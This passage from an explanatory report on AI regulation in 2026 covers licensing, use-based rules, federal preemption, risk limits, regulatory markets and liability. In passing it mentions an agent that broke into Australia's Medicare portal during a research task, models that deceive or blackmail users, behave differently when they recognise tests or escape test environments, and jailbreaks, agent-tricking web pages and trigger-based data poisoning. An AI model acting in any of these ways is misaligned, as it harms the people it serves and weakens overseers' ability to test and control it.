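| ARI's emergency order | Named senior officials, then a court after 72 hours | Severe harm that is present or imminent | The same activities, including by recall |
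| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | Running systems |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in advance | Meeting the definition of superintelligence | Its release, and advanced development until an agency exists |

None of these bills was law when Crowell & Moring surveyed them in mid-November. The firm expected the new Democratic majorities in Congress to push for AI safety legislation, but thought divided government made the legislation's scope and timing uncertain.

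### Who should have to prove what

A licensing law requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, whereas an emergency power requires the government to show that it is dangerous. This difference may not matter much when good tests exist, because the evidence will usually settle the question. It matters more for risks that nobody can yet test well, such as a model with hidden goals. Because neither side can prove its case, a strict licensing law would block nearly every model, while the government could use an emergency power to block almost none.

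A government's power to block a model should probably vary with the risk. A government could require developers to get their security approved before a large training run, because security experts have fairly settled standards and the theft of a model can't be undone. It could also license the publication of weights, which can't be undone either. For hosted models, a power to stop a release on specific evidence seems more proportionate than a full release licence while tests are weak, provided that developers must run the available tests and share the results. The case for a full licence will become stronger if better tests for deception or loss of control appear.

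Licensing could also help the dominant companies. They can afford lawyers and long reviews, and their former employees may end up running the agency. *Certified Safe* calls the burden on small companies a "shallow" problem, meaning one that is easily solved. It also expects few applicants, because frontier training costs so much. But it cites a projection that the cost of reaching the abilities associated with its 10^26 threshold could fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If that happened and the threshold didn't change, many small firms would need licences.

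An overloaded agency might also rely on the companies it regulates for money and staff. More than half of the FDA's budget for medical product safety comes from fees that companies pay. The FAA employs more than 1,400 people to certify aircraft, but in 2020 only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI worked in government. A small agency could manage a few applications a year, particularly with help from academics, but it would struggle if developers updated their models every few weeks and each update needed approval.

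The Fable 5 episode is a good reason to worry about political abuse. A president could use a licence to reward friendly companies, extract concessions or punish a developer that refused military work. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would make this harder. They would also make an honest official's warning about a dangerous model easier to believe. The danger of abuse would remain without a new law, since the government in June already had enough power to take a model away from customers worldwide, and no rules for using that power.

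Open-weight models limit what any of these powers can achieve. A government can forbid a company under its jurisdiction to publish weights, but it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing its own. If a freely available foreign model can already do what a blocked American model does, blocking the American one protects few people. Anthropic made a similar argument about GPT-5.5. An agency should therefore ask how much a release would add to existing risks. But if it considers only one model at a time, it could approve ten models that are each slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total increase could be large.

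Having no power to stop a release also causes problems. In 1937 the FDA could only seize bottles of a poison that was already in people's homes. In June 2026 officials asked Anthropic to hold back a model they believed was dangerous, and when that failed they used a law written for exports. If they were wrong about the danger, Anthropic's customers lost more than two weeks of service unnecessarily. Neither the request nor the export directive would have contained a dangerous model whose weights were already public, because the copies could not have been seized like the bottles.

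## Would it be enough to regulate how AI is used?

A government could avoid most of the problems with tests, audits and licences by regulating the people and organisations that use AI instead of its developers. A bank would be responsible for a discriminatory loan decision, and a hospital for a faulty diagnosis, whichever model they had used.

Some supporters of use-based regulation want governments to enforce existing laws and add few new ones. Others want new duties for particular uses, such as hiring or lending, that apply before anyone is harmed. These duties fall on every organisation that uses AI for a listed purpose, however careful it is, whereas enforcing existing law places very little burden on a careful business.

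### The case for regulating use

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for enforcing existing law. He points out that governments hold people liable for what they do online but have never put regulatory duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email. Similarly, attacking someone with a hammer is a crime, but no special law tells manufacturers how to make hammers. Fraud and civil-rights violations are still illegal when committed with AI. Perault would spend money on enforcement, for example by training prosecutors and helping agencies share information. He would add new laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits outweigh the costs and any harm to competition.

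Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from light regulation of development. One of his main arguments is that large companies can afford the lawyers that such regulation requires and start-ups can't. This is a weak argument against a law like California's SB 53, whose heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. It may even be an argument against some use rules, because many start-ups sell products built on other companies' models. Detailed rules on hiring software would burden a ten-person company that makes it much more than rules on frontier training would.

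Scientists without such investments have reached similar conclusions. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, argued in a 2017 report on machine learning that overarching regulation would be inappropriate but that some uses might merit restriction, according to Ritchie and colleagues. A good engineering reason for this view is that the same image classifier can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, and an error rate that is trivial in the first use can be deadly in the second. A hospital can also make an unreliable model safer by having a radiologist check every scan. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose relying on rules about use for frontier AI, agree that safety often depends mainly on the systems and processes around a model.

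Sector regulators already understand those settings. A medicines agency knows how to judge a diagnostic tool, and a financial regulator knows how to recognise an unfair loan. Britain based its policy on this expertise, asking existing regulators to govern AI where it is used. Its 2021 strategy acknowledged that regulators might contradict one another, or that their overlapping powers might burden companies unnecessarily. Four of them had set up a forum in 2020 to coordinate their work on digital issues. Ritchie and colleagues report that ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 increased concern that Britain's approach might be insufficient.

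The Trump administration chose a similar approach in March 2026. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration's legislative framework opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and favoured existing regulators and industry-led standards. Three months later, when officials wanted Claude Fable 5 off the market, they used export law because they had no sector regulator to turn to.

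### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes new duties on particular uses of AI, separately from its rules on general-purpose models. Since February 2025, it has also banned a few uses. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use it to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile.

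High-risk uses are legal but regulated. They include AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A system on the list can be exempt from these rules if it only does a narrow or preparatory task that doesn't materially influence a decision, unless it profiles people.

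The Act divides duties between "providers", who put a system on the market under their own name, and "deployers", who use it in their work. Suppose a small software company builds a tool on Model V, the invented model from earlier, to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and a public hospital buys it.

| Organisation | What the Act would require |
|---|---|
| Model V's developer | Give the software company information about the model's abilities and limits, under the separate rules for general-purpose models |
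| Software company (provider) | Manage risks, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, show that it conforms to the Act before selling it, and monitor it afterwards |
| Hospital (deployer) | Follow the instructions, assign a trained person to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants about it, and assess its effects on their fundamental rights before first use |

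The software company's list is the longest, but it does most of this work once, while every customer has to do its own. If V is the provider's cost, H the cost to each hospital and n the number of hospitals, the total cost is

V + n × H.

Suppose the software company spends €400,000 on compliance, and 400 hospitals spend €20,000 each. The total is €8.4 million, and the hospitals pay €8 million of it directly. They would probably pay much of the rest through higher prices. (These figures are invented, but the hospitals' share would grow with n whatever the figures were.)

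Some of this repetition is useful. A tool that ranks thousands of applicants well in a large city may do badly at a rural hospital that gets 30, and only the hospital can find that out.

The hospital's position is worse if it doesn't buy the tool and a recruiter instead pastes the applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking. Under the Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. On a strict reading, the hospital would then have to document and test a system it did not build and can't inspect. A careful hospital would forbid this use of chatbots, but a careless one might not know its recruiters were doing it.

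None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The amendment also added bans covering AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Europe therefore has some experience of banning uses of AI, but almost none of enforcing duties on high-risk uses.

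### Texas' HB 1709 and the burden on users

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use rules can be much more burdensome than rules on developers, because they cover far more activities and people. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, when a narrower bill replaced it. Legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed laws with the same basic framework.

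As introduced, HB 1709 would have covered developers, distributors and users of AI, except small businesses. Those covered would have had to write a risk management plan and an "algorithmic impact assessment" for every use of a system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on whether, or on what terms, a consumer could get services such as banking, insurance and healthcare, or opportunities such as jobs. The bill would have applied to simple machine-learning systems as well as frontier models.

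Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such documents might be reasonable for a bank that lets AI decide on loans. But they object that the bill defined a decision so broadly that it included the small choices leading up to a final one. An employer might need an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and another if a language model helped write the job description.

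Their example involves a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but the same reasoning applies to a large hospital. Regulating the advertisement is also less absurd than they suggest. An algorithm that shows a well-paid job mostly to men can discriminate before anyone has applied, and the EU's list of high-risk uses expressly includes targeting job advertisements. The job description is a better example of excessive regulation. EU law would probably exempt it as preparatory work, but under HB 1709 employers would have had to hope that judges would read the text narrowly.

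Regulating use could slow the adoption of AI as well as create paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that companies using AI would have to answer technical questions that experts struggle with, and that some would decide not to use it at all. In others, they expect senior managers to take control of how employees could use it. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who found that the economic benefits of a new general-purpose technology often come from its spread through the economy, which works best when many people can experiment. Rules that discourage customers also burden developers indirectly, by shrinking their market.

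This is a strong argument against HB 1709's drafting, but it doesn't show that rules on developers could replace rules on use. HB 1709 was meant to prevent discrimination, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal does not address. A law covering five to ten frontier developers would do nothing about a small company's biased credit-scoring system. The cost comparison is therefore partly between laws with different purposes.

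Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the US Justice Department had both sued over it. The new version, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, mainly requires notices to the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Europe and Colorado both retreated before anyone could measure the costs of their rules or the harms they prevented. Their retreats show how much opposition broad rules on use can provoke, but not whether opponents estimated the burden correctly.

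### Where rules on use stop working

Use rules work best when a known organisation uses AI for a known purpose. A general-purpose agent may have no fixed purpose. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching public spending on medicine, which no legislator would have listed as a high-risk use. The danger came from how the agent pursued the task. Perault's comparison with hammers also fails, because a hammer doesn't choose how to do a job. Legislators could list more uses, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators, as generalists with little time, can foresee what increasingly capable models will do, especially if the models enable new kinds of scientific, commercial or military activity.

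Some faults also originate in training and stay hidden from users. A hospital using a model that has learned to deceive people is unlikely to discover this and can't retrain the model. The hospital may even be the victim, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it makes little sense to rely on rules for users when the worry is that an AI system might blackmail or defraud them.

Criminals are a different difficulty, since they already ignore the laws against fraud and hacking. A rational offender is deterred only if

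p × S > G,

where p is the chance of punishment, S is how bad the punishment would be in money terms, and G is the gain from the crime. Suppose that a fraud brings in $50,000 and the punishment is as bad as losing $1 million. The offender needs to expect a chance of punishment above 5 per cent to be deterred. If prosecutors can win 500 such cases a year and criminals commit 5,000 frauds, the chance is 10 per cent. If AI makes fraud so easy that there are 50,000 a year, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the law stops deterring, although nobody has changed a word of it.

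Perault's proposal to spend more on enforcement addresses this problem. But prosecutors would need ten times the capacity to restore the earlier odds, and more money doesn't help much with offenders in countries that won't extradite them. It may be cheaper to make the model refuse to help with fraud, which only someone who controls the model can do.

A user can run an open-weight model privately, so the developer can't refuse requests or keep records of them. This makes rules on use hard to enforce against someone who wants to misuse the model. But rules on use have an advantage over rules on developers when the developer is abroad. Texas can't make a Chinese company write a safety framework for a model that anyone can download, but it can hold a Texas hospital responsible for how the hospital uses it.

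Punishment also comes too late for the largest harms. No prison sentence could make up for a pandemic, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or avoid capture. Governments deal with comparable dangers partly by controlling access. They ban murder by poison and also restrict who can buy the most dangerous pathogens.

Rules on use therefore seem necessary for discrimination, medical errors and similar harms, which depend on the setting and can usually be traced to an organisation. These rules are not enough for theft of a model, accidents during testing or attacks by people the law can't reach. They do have the advantage of leaving researchers free, but in 2026 some of the research itself harmed outsiders.

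### What monitoring after release can add

A developer can't establish before release that a model will always be safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several ways a widely used system can go wrong later, including jailbreaks, web pages that trick agents, and material planted in the training data to make the model malfunction when it meets a certain trigger. Any of these could make systems across the economy fail, even if the model had no dangerous abilities of its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a widely deployed system needs continuous monitoring, as a lot of other important software already does.

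Monitoring can find rare faults that no single user would notice. Suppose the nursing tool wrongly rejects 1 applicant in 1,000 because of an error in how it reads foreign qualifications. A hospital with 200 applicants a year has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing any such case that year, and if it did see one, it would probably think it was a coincidence. Across 400 similar hospitals there would be about 80 cases a year. If hospitals keep logs and report problems, the software company can find the pattern and correct the error for everyone. The AI Act is designed to work this way. Deployers must watch for risks and tell the provider, and the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs. When a serious incident occurs, the provider must normally report it to the authorities within 15 days.

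The developer of a hosted model can also see patterns of misuse. A hospital under attack sees only its own network, but Model V's developer might notice someone using an account to look for flaws in the software of dozens of hospitals, and close the account. Governments could use this kind of information to make restrictions more precise. Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let an emergency order restrict a model only for particular people, purposes or channels of access. Officials could then stop strangers from using Model V to write exploits without taking away the nursing tool.

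Monitoring has drawbacks too. The developer has to examine what customers do, which may include confidential medical or legal work. Monitoring also depends on someone recognising a warning, and OpenAI's staff failed to recognise one before the Hugging Face attack. The developer of an open-weight model may not be able to see how it is used. Monitoring usually detects a new kind of harm only after someone has suffered it, so it works better for frequent, small harms than for a single catastrophe.

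These duties concern a model's use, but many of them fall on its developer. Whether that makes them rules on use or on development has become an important question in American law.

### Dividing power between Washington and the states

In the United States, Congress can override (preempt) state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, is narrower. For three years, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of an AI model, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). States would keep their laws on how people deploy and use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence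 Act (Discussion Draft)* adds that generally applicable laws and common-law remedies would also remain.

Trahan explained the division to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She thinks a single federal standard makes sense for a model's weights and architecture, but not for products or their deployment and use. States would keep their authority where AI affects people directly, as in housing, hiring, healthcare and credit. She said she would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, because without one it would amount to a moratorium. The three-year limit was meant to force Congress to return to the subject. By contrast, she said, Congress has never had to seriously re-examine Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

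Supporters included the technology trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make it harder for American companies to compete with China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

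The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, immediately questioned the preemption clause. Representative Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Hendrix reports. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that some critics thought the draft took away the wrong power, because how developers build a system matters most for its safety. Others feared that the clause would apply more broadly than its sponsors intended. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would almost certainly use it to challenge state laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast reported in November.

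The patchwork argument supports this draft less than it seems to. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. But rules on use are the most likely to slow adoption, and the draft would have left those to the states. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about where the burden falls, a hospital group operating in ten states would still have faced ten sets of rules for its hiring tool, while a few large developers would have faced only one set.

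### Where development ends and use begins

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive the draft, but it might not if it also required them to train or test the chatbots differently before release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also raises the question of where to draw the line between the two.

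California's SB 942 shows how hard it is to separate regulating the use of AI from regulating its development. It concerns watermarks on AI-generated content, which matter because of what people do with the content, but someone has to build the watermark into the system. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the draft would override parts of SB 942, as well as AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan nevertheless told Hendrix that states could regulate the "design of AI systems" once a model was released. She was probably distinguishing the model from the products that companies build with it, but a company that sells both may change them together.

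Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of the draft's safety provisions in July, would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. This covers fewer subjects than the draft's "development", but the bill as introduced set no end date for the restriction. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the section, although a court might question whether duties those states had already enacted count as "new".

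| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports for frontier developers | Barred for three years | Barred, with no end date |
| Summaries of training data (AB 2013) | Barred for three years | Probably allowed, unless they concern catastrophic risk |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content (SB 942) | Partly barred for three years | Probably allowed |
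| A chatbot law that requires different training before release | Unclear | Probably allowed, and expressly so if it specifically protects minors |
| Duties on employers that use hiring tools | Allowed | Allowed |

The July bill also exempts state laws on use, but only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". Trahan had said in June that states could regulate activities "upon or after" release. Under the July text, the exemption would no longer cover a state law that regulates release itself, though the bill would still override that law only in the three listed areas.

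It isn't always obvious who counts as a developer. The bill's definition includes anyone who trains or owns a model for internal use and excludes only those who are "solely" deployers. A hospital that trained its own triage model would plausibly be a developer. One part of the incident-reporting category covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with catastrophic harm as only one example. If a state health department required the hospital to report the model's mistakes, the hospital could argue in court that federal law forbids the requirement. It might well lose, since the category's title refers to frontier AI and states may still regulate users. But this is the kind of lawsuit the 203 lawmakers feared.

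### From a ceiling to a floor

The revised bill that Trahan summarised in November would turn Section 9 into "floor preemption". Lau and colleagues say this means federal law would override only less strict state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

A federal floor would answer the objection that Congress was removing protections, but it would deny the industry much of what it wanted. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said at a conference on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonised approach. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from difficult states. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so.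 Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections, and that courts could resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed dividing regulation by subject, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states handling children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This would avoid some arguments about where development ends, because a state could regulate a chatbot's effect on children without determining whether its training or its use caused that effect. The division would also threaten Fiefia's own bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

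A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets a stricter deadline for incident reports than California's law does, but it does not protect employees who report serious dangers, as California's law does. If courts compared the laws one provision at a time, California would lose its deadline and keep its protection for employees. If they compared the laws as a whole, a judge would have to decide whether faster incident reports matter more than protection for whistleblowers.

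## Can rules target outcomes through risk limits and liability?

The dispute over where development ends and use begins would matter less if the law targeted only outcomes. A government could limit in advance how much risk a company may create, or make the company pay after harm occurs. Officials would not need to know which safety practices work best, but they would need to measure the risk or trace the harm, and both are unusually hard with frontier models.

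### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden death that nearby residents already face from other accidents. Engineers also use a more practical target of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The FAA expects a failure that would bring down an airliner to be "extremely improbable", defined in its guidance as about one in a billion flight hours.

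Nobody tests an aircraft for a billion hours. Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts, which they know from long experience. Suppose that an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, that any one of them is enough to steer it, and that each fails once in 1,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

10^-3 × 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-9.

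The assumption that failures are independent can be badly wrong. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. More than 100 people died in the crash landing.

### What a limit for a frontier model would require

To write a similar limit for frontier models, legislators would first have to say which harm counts, over what period, and whether the limit applies to one model or to all of them together. Suppose they accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that frontier models cause a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths. If ten developers each run five models and the limit is divided equally among the models, each model may add at most 1 in 500,000 to that yearly chance.

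Someone then has to check that Model V, the invented model from earlier, stays below its share. Testers could run it many times and look for a dangerous action, such as breaking out of a test environment. If the model does this in a fraction r of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)^n. For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, n has to be about

3 / r.

Testers would therefore need about 3 million clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in a million. Anthropic's review of its hacking tests covered 141,006 runs. Even if every one had been clean, the review would have shown only that the rate was probably below 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a model that does 100 million tasks a day could misbehave more than 2,000 times a day. Most of those actions would hurt nobody, but no one knows what fraction would lead to a disaster, and without that fraction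 the test can't show whether the model meets the legal limit.

More computing power can supply more runs, but the calculation also assumes that tests resemble real use. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and attackers don't choose requests at random but keep searching until they find one that works. The damage also depends on things outside the model, such as how quickly hospitals repair their software. Engineers can't multiply failure rates as they do for independent hydraulic systems, because if a developer uses one copy of Model V to monitor another, both may miss the same problems.

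*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a more modest use for risk limits. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to help set limits on a model's abilities, which testers can measure more reliably than risk, instead of basing release decisions mainly on risk estimates. This seems sensible, but the resulting rule targets abilities rather than outcomes.

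Numerical rules are easier to enforce when they concern something an official can count. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese technical standard that requires a generative model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and at most 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. The second limit stops developers from passing by making a model that refuses everything. But a model can pass while answering 1 forbidden question in 20. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. That may be tolerable for offensive jokes, but not for instructions on making a pathogen.

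### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to set outcomes and let private companies work out how to achieve them. They first published the idea in 2019. They think legislators and agencies are too slow to turn broad goals into technical requirements, so governments leave the details to industry standards bodies, which voters can't hold to account. That worked for screw threads and steam boilers because everyone agreed on the goals, such as preventing boiler explosions. It works less well for questions such as what counts as unfair discrimination.

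Industry standards can also be vague. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, tells a company to adopt objectives such as fairness and to assess its effects on people, but the company decides how to measure them.

A regulatory market would work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
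2. Companies and non-profit groups apply for licences to act as private regulators. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every developer to hire a licensed regulator. The developer can choose between regulators and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and can fine it. It may also build its own tools, such as software that automatically samples and checks a bank's transactions.
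5. The government audits the results. It can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence, or attach conditions to it, if the regulator's clients fall short.

These regulators would have more power than the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who assess a plan that the developer wrote. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on how much safety they require, because the government sets that. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into building better safety tools, a job they think governments are poorly suited to.

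Their example for frontier models is the risk that someone uses one to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose work justified high confidence that even skilled attackers could not get useful help from a model. The experts would at first decide for themselves what "high confidence" meant, then add more specific requirements or measurements as they learned more.

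This example shows how hard it is to regulate severe risks by outcome. A government can count self-driving car crashes, but it needs to prevent biological attacks before there are any to count. The experts would therefore judge whether the red-teaming was good enough, which is much closer to reviewing a company's methods.

Licensing private regulators may have a clearer advantage across borders. For facial recognition, Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators, some of which audit training data while others test a system's results or convene a panel of citizens. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company hires one accepted in the markets it wants to enter. The United States and China would not have to agree on a technical standard. This suits harms that stay within a country, such as biased policing. It helps less with a catastrophe that crosses borders, because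 everyone's safety would depend on the country with the most lenient regulator.

### The danger of lenient regulators

Private regulators, like the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, could compete for clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and give two examples of what can happen when private regulators are poorly supervised. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their errors, gave investors a misleading picture of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, despite repeated reports from government inspectors that the agency's oversight was inadequate, before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

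Hadfield and Clark's main safeguard is the threat that a regulator will lose its licence. They also want governments to cap each regulator's share of the market, make it easy for developers to switch, and use competition law against collusion. Rival regulators would have a reason to report one that cheated. Supervision might also be easier, since a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

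The United States has only five to ten frontier AI developers, which may not be enough business for several regulators. A regulator that loses a single client could lose a large part of its income. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI.

Revoking regulators' licences based on results also works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, while those of a lenient one have a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the lenient regulator still has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record. Officials would therefore need to test regulators in other ways, such as by attacking a sample of the models those regulators had approved. Hadfield and Clark propose something similar for other AI systems.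 Such tests would require many government experts, whose scarcity is one reason for the scheme. Hadfield and Clark accept that a regulatory market would reduce the need for public money and expertise but not remove it.

A serious accident could also push legislators to the opposite extreme, dictating detailed methods. Private regulators would then lose much of their authority, and developers might stop cooperating with them.

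### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

The other way to regulate outcomes is through liability. Suppose one of the hospitals that criminals attacked using Model V sues the model's developer. The rule the court applies determines what the hospital must prove.

| Rule | What the hospital must prove | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the break-in | Whether a careful developer would have tested the model more or checked who its customers were |
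| Product liability | The model was defective, and the defect caused the break-in | Whether a model is defective if it does what a user asks |
| Strict liability | The model caused the break-in | How much the model contributed, compared with the criminals |

American courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose checking customers' identities would have cost $2 million and halved a 10 per cent chance of a break-in that did $50 million of harm. The checks would have prevented $2.5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped them was careless.

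A developer that took every such precaution owes nothing under negligence, even if Model V still does a lot of damage, so it has little financial reason to ask whether it should release the model at all. Under strict liability, it must also pay for harm that the precautions didn't prevent. But a developer rarely collects all the benefits of its model, such as the money that other hospitals save when a software supplier uses Model V to fix a flaw. If it has to pay for all the harm, it may therefore hold back models that would do more good than harm.

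Product liability is often less strict in practice than its name suggests. Many American courts require a victim who challenges a product's design to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether the company was careless. An outsider will find this hard to show for a neural network, because even its developers can't fully explain how its design produces its behaviour.

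### Harm larger than a company can pay

None of these rules by itself solves the problem of the judgment-proof company, which Shavell identified as one reason to prefer regulation. Suppose that a precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points. Society gains

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

If the developer can pay only $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, the precaution saves it

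0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

A precaution that costs $300 million is therefore clearly worthwhile for society but a bad investment for the company, and greater legal liability would not change this.

Making several companies liable helps a little. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI-risk advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make every frontier developer in the chain that led to a catastrophe strictly liable for all of the harm. If the harm were $1 trillion and two developers could each pay $100 billion, victims could recover $200 billion, only a fifth of the total.

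### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks courts could treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, a category that already includes blasting with explosives, and hold developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. His more original idea is to collect the money for a catastrophe before it happens. When a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation, to reflect the risk of a much larger harm that the company could never pay for.

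Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause and A the most that the company can pay. The expected harm that the company would never pay for is p × (L − A). If q is the chance of a near miss, the punitive damages D should satisfy

q × D = p × (L − A).

Suppose that the catastrophe in the earlier example has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening and a near miss has a 4 per cent chance. Then D is

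0.002 × $900 billion / 0.04 = $45 billion.

Now suppose the $300 million precaution halves both chances. It saves the company an expected $100 million from the catastrophe, as before, and 2 per cent of $45 billion, or $900 million, from near misses. The total of $1 billion equals the precaution's value to society, so the company has good reason to buy it.

The proposal works only if near misses are common enough. The company can't pay more than $100 billion in punitive damages either, so in this example near misses must be at least nine times as likely as catastrophes. If a model's first serious failure were catastrophic, courts would have had no earlier case in which to impose punitive damages for that risk.

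Current American law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only when a defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, and Weil would remove that condition. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. That suggests a maximum of about $90 million for a near miss that did $10 million in damage, a tiny fraction of $45 billion. A 1993 ruling gives Weil's plan some support, because the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the victim's loss, partly on the grounds that the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But no court has used that reasoning to justify an award close to the size his plan requires.

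### Proof, causation and harm that nobody can undo

To set punitive damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. Tests can't establish that probability for a risk limit, and a judge would have only the few weeks of a trial to estimate it. Experts might disagree about whether the break-in at Hugging Face was a near miss or an expensive but contained accident.

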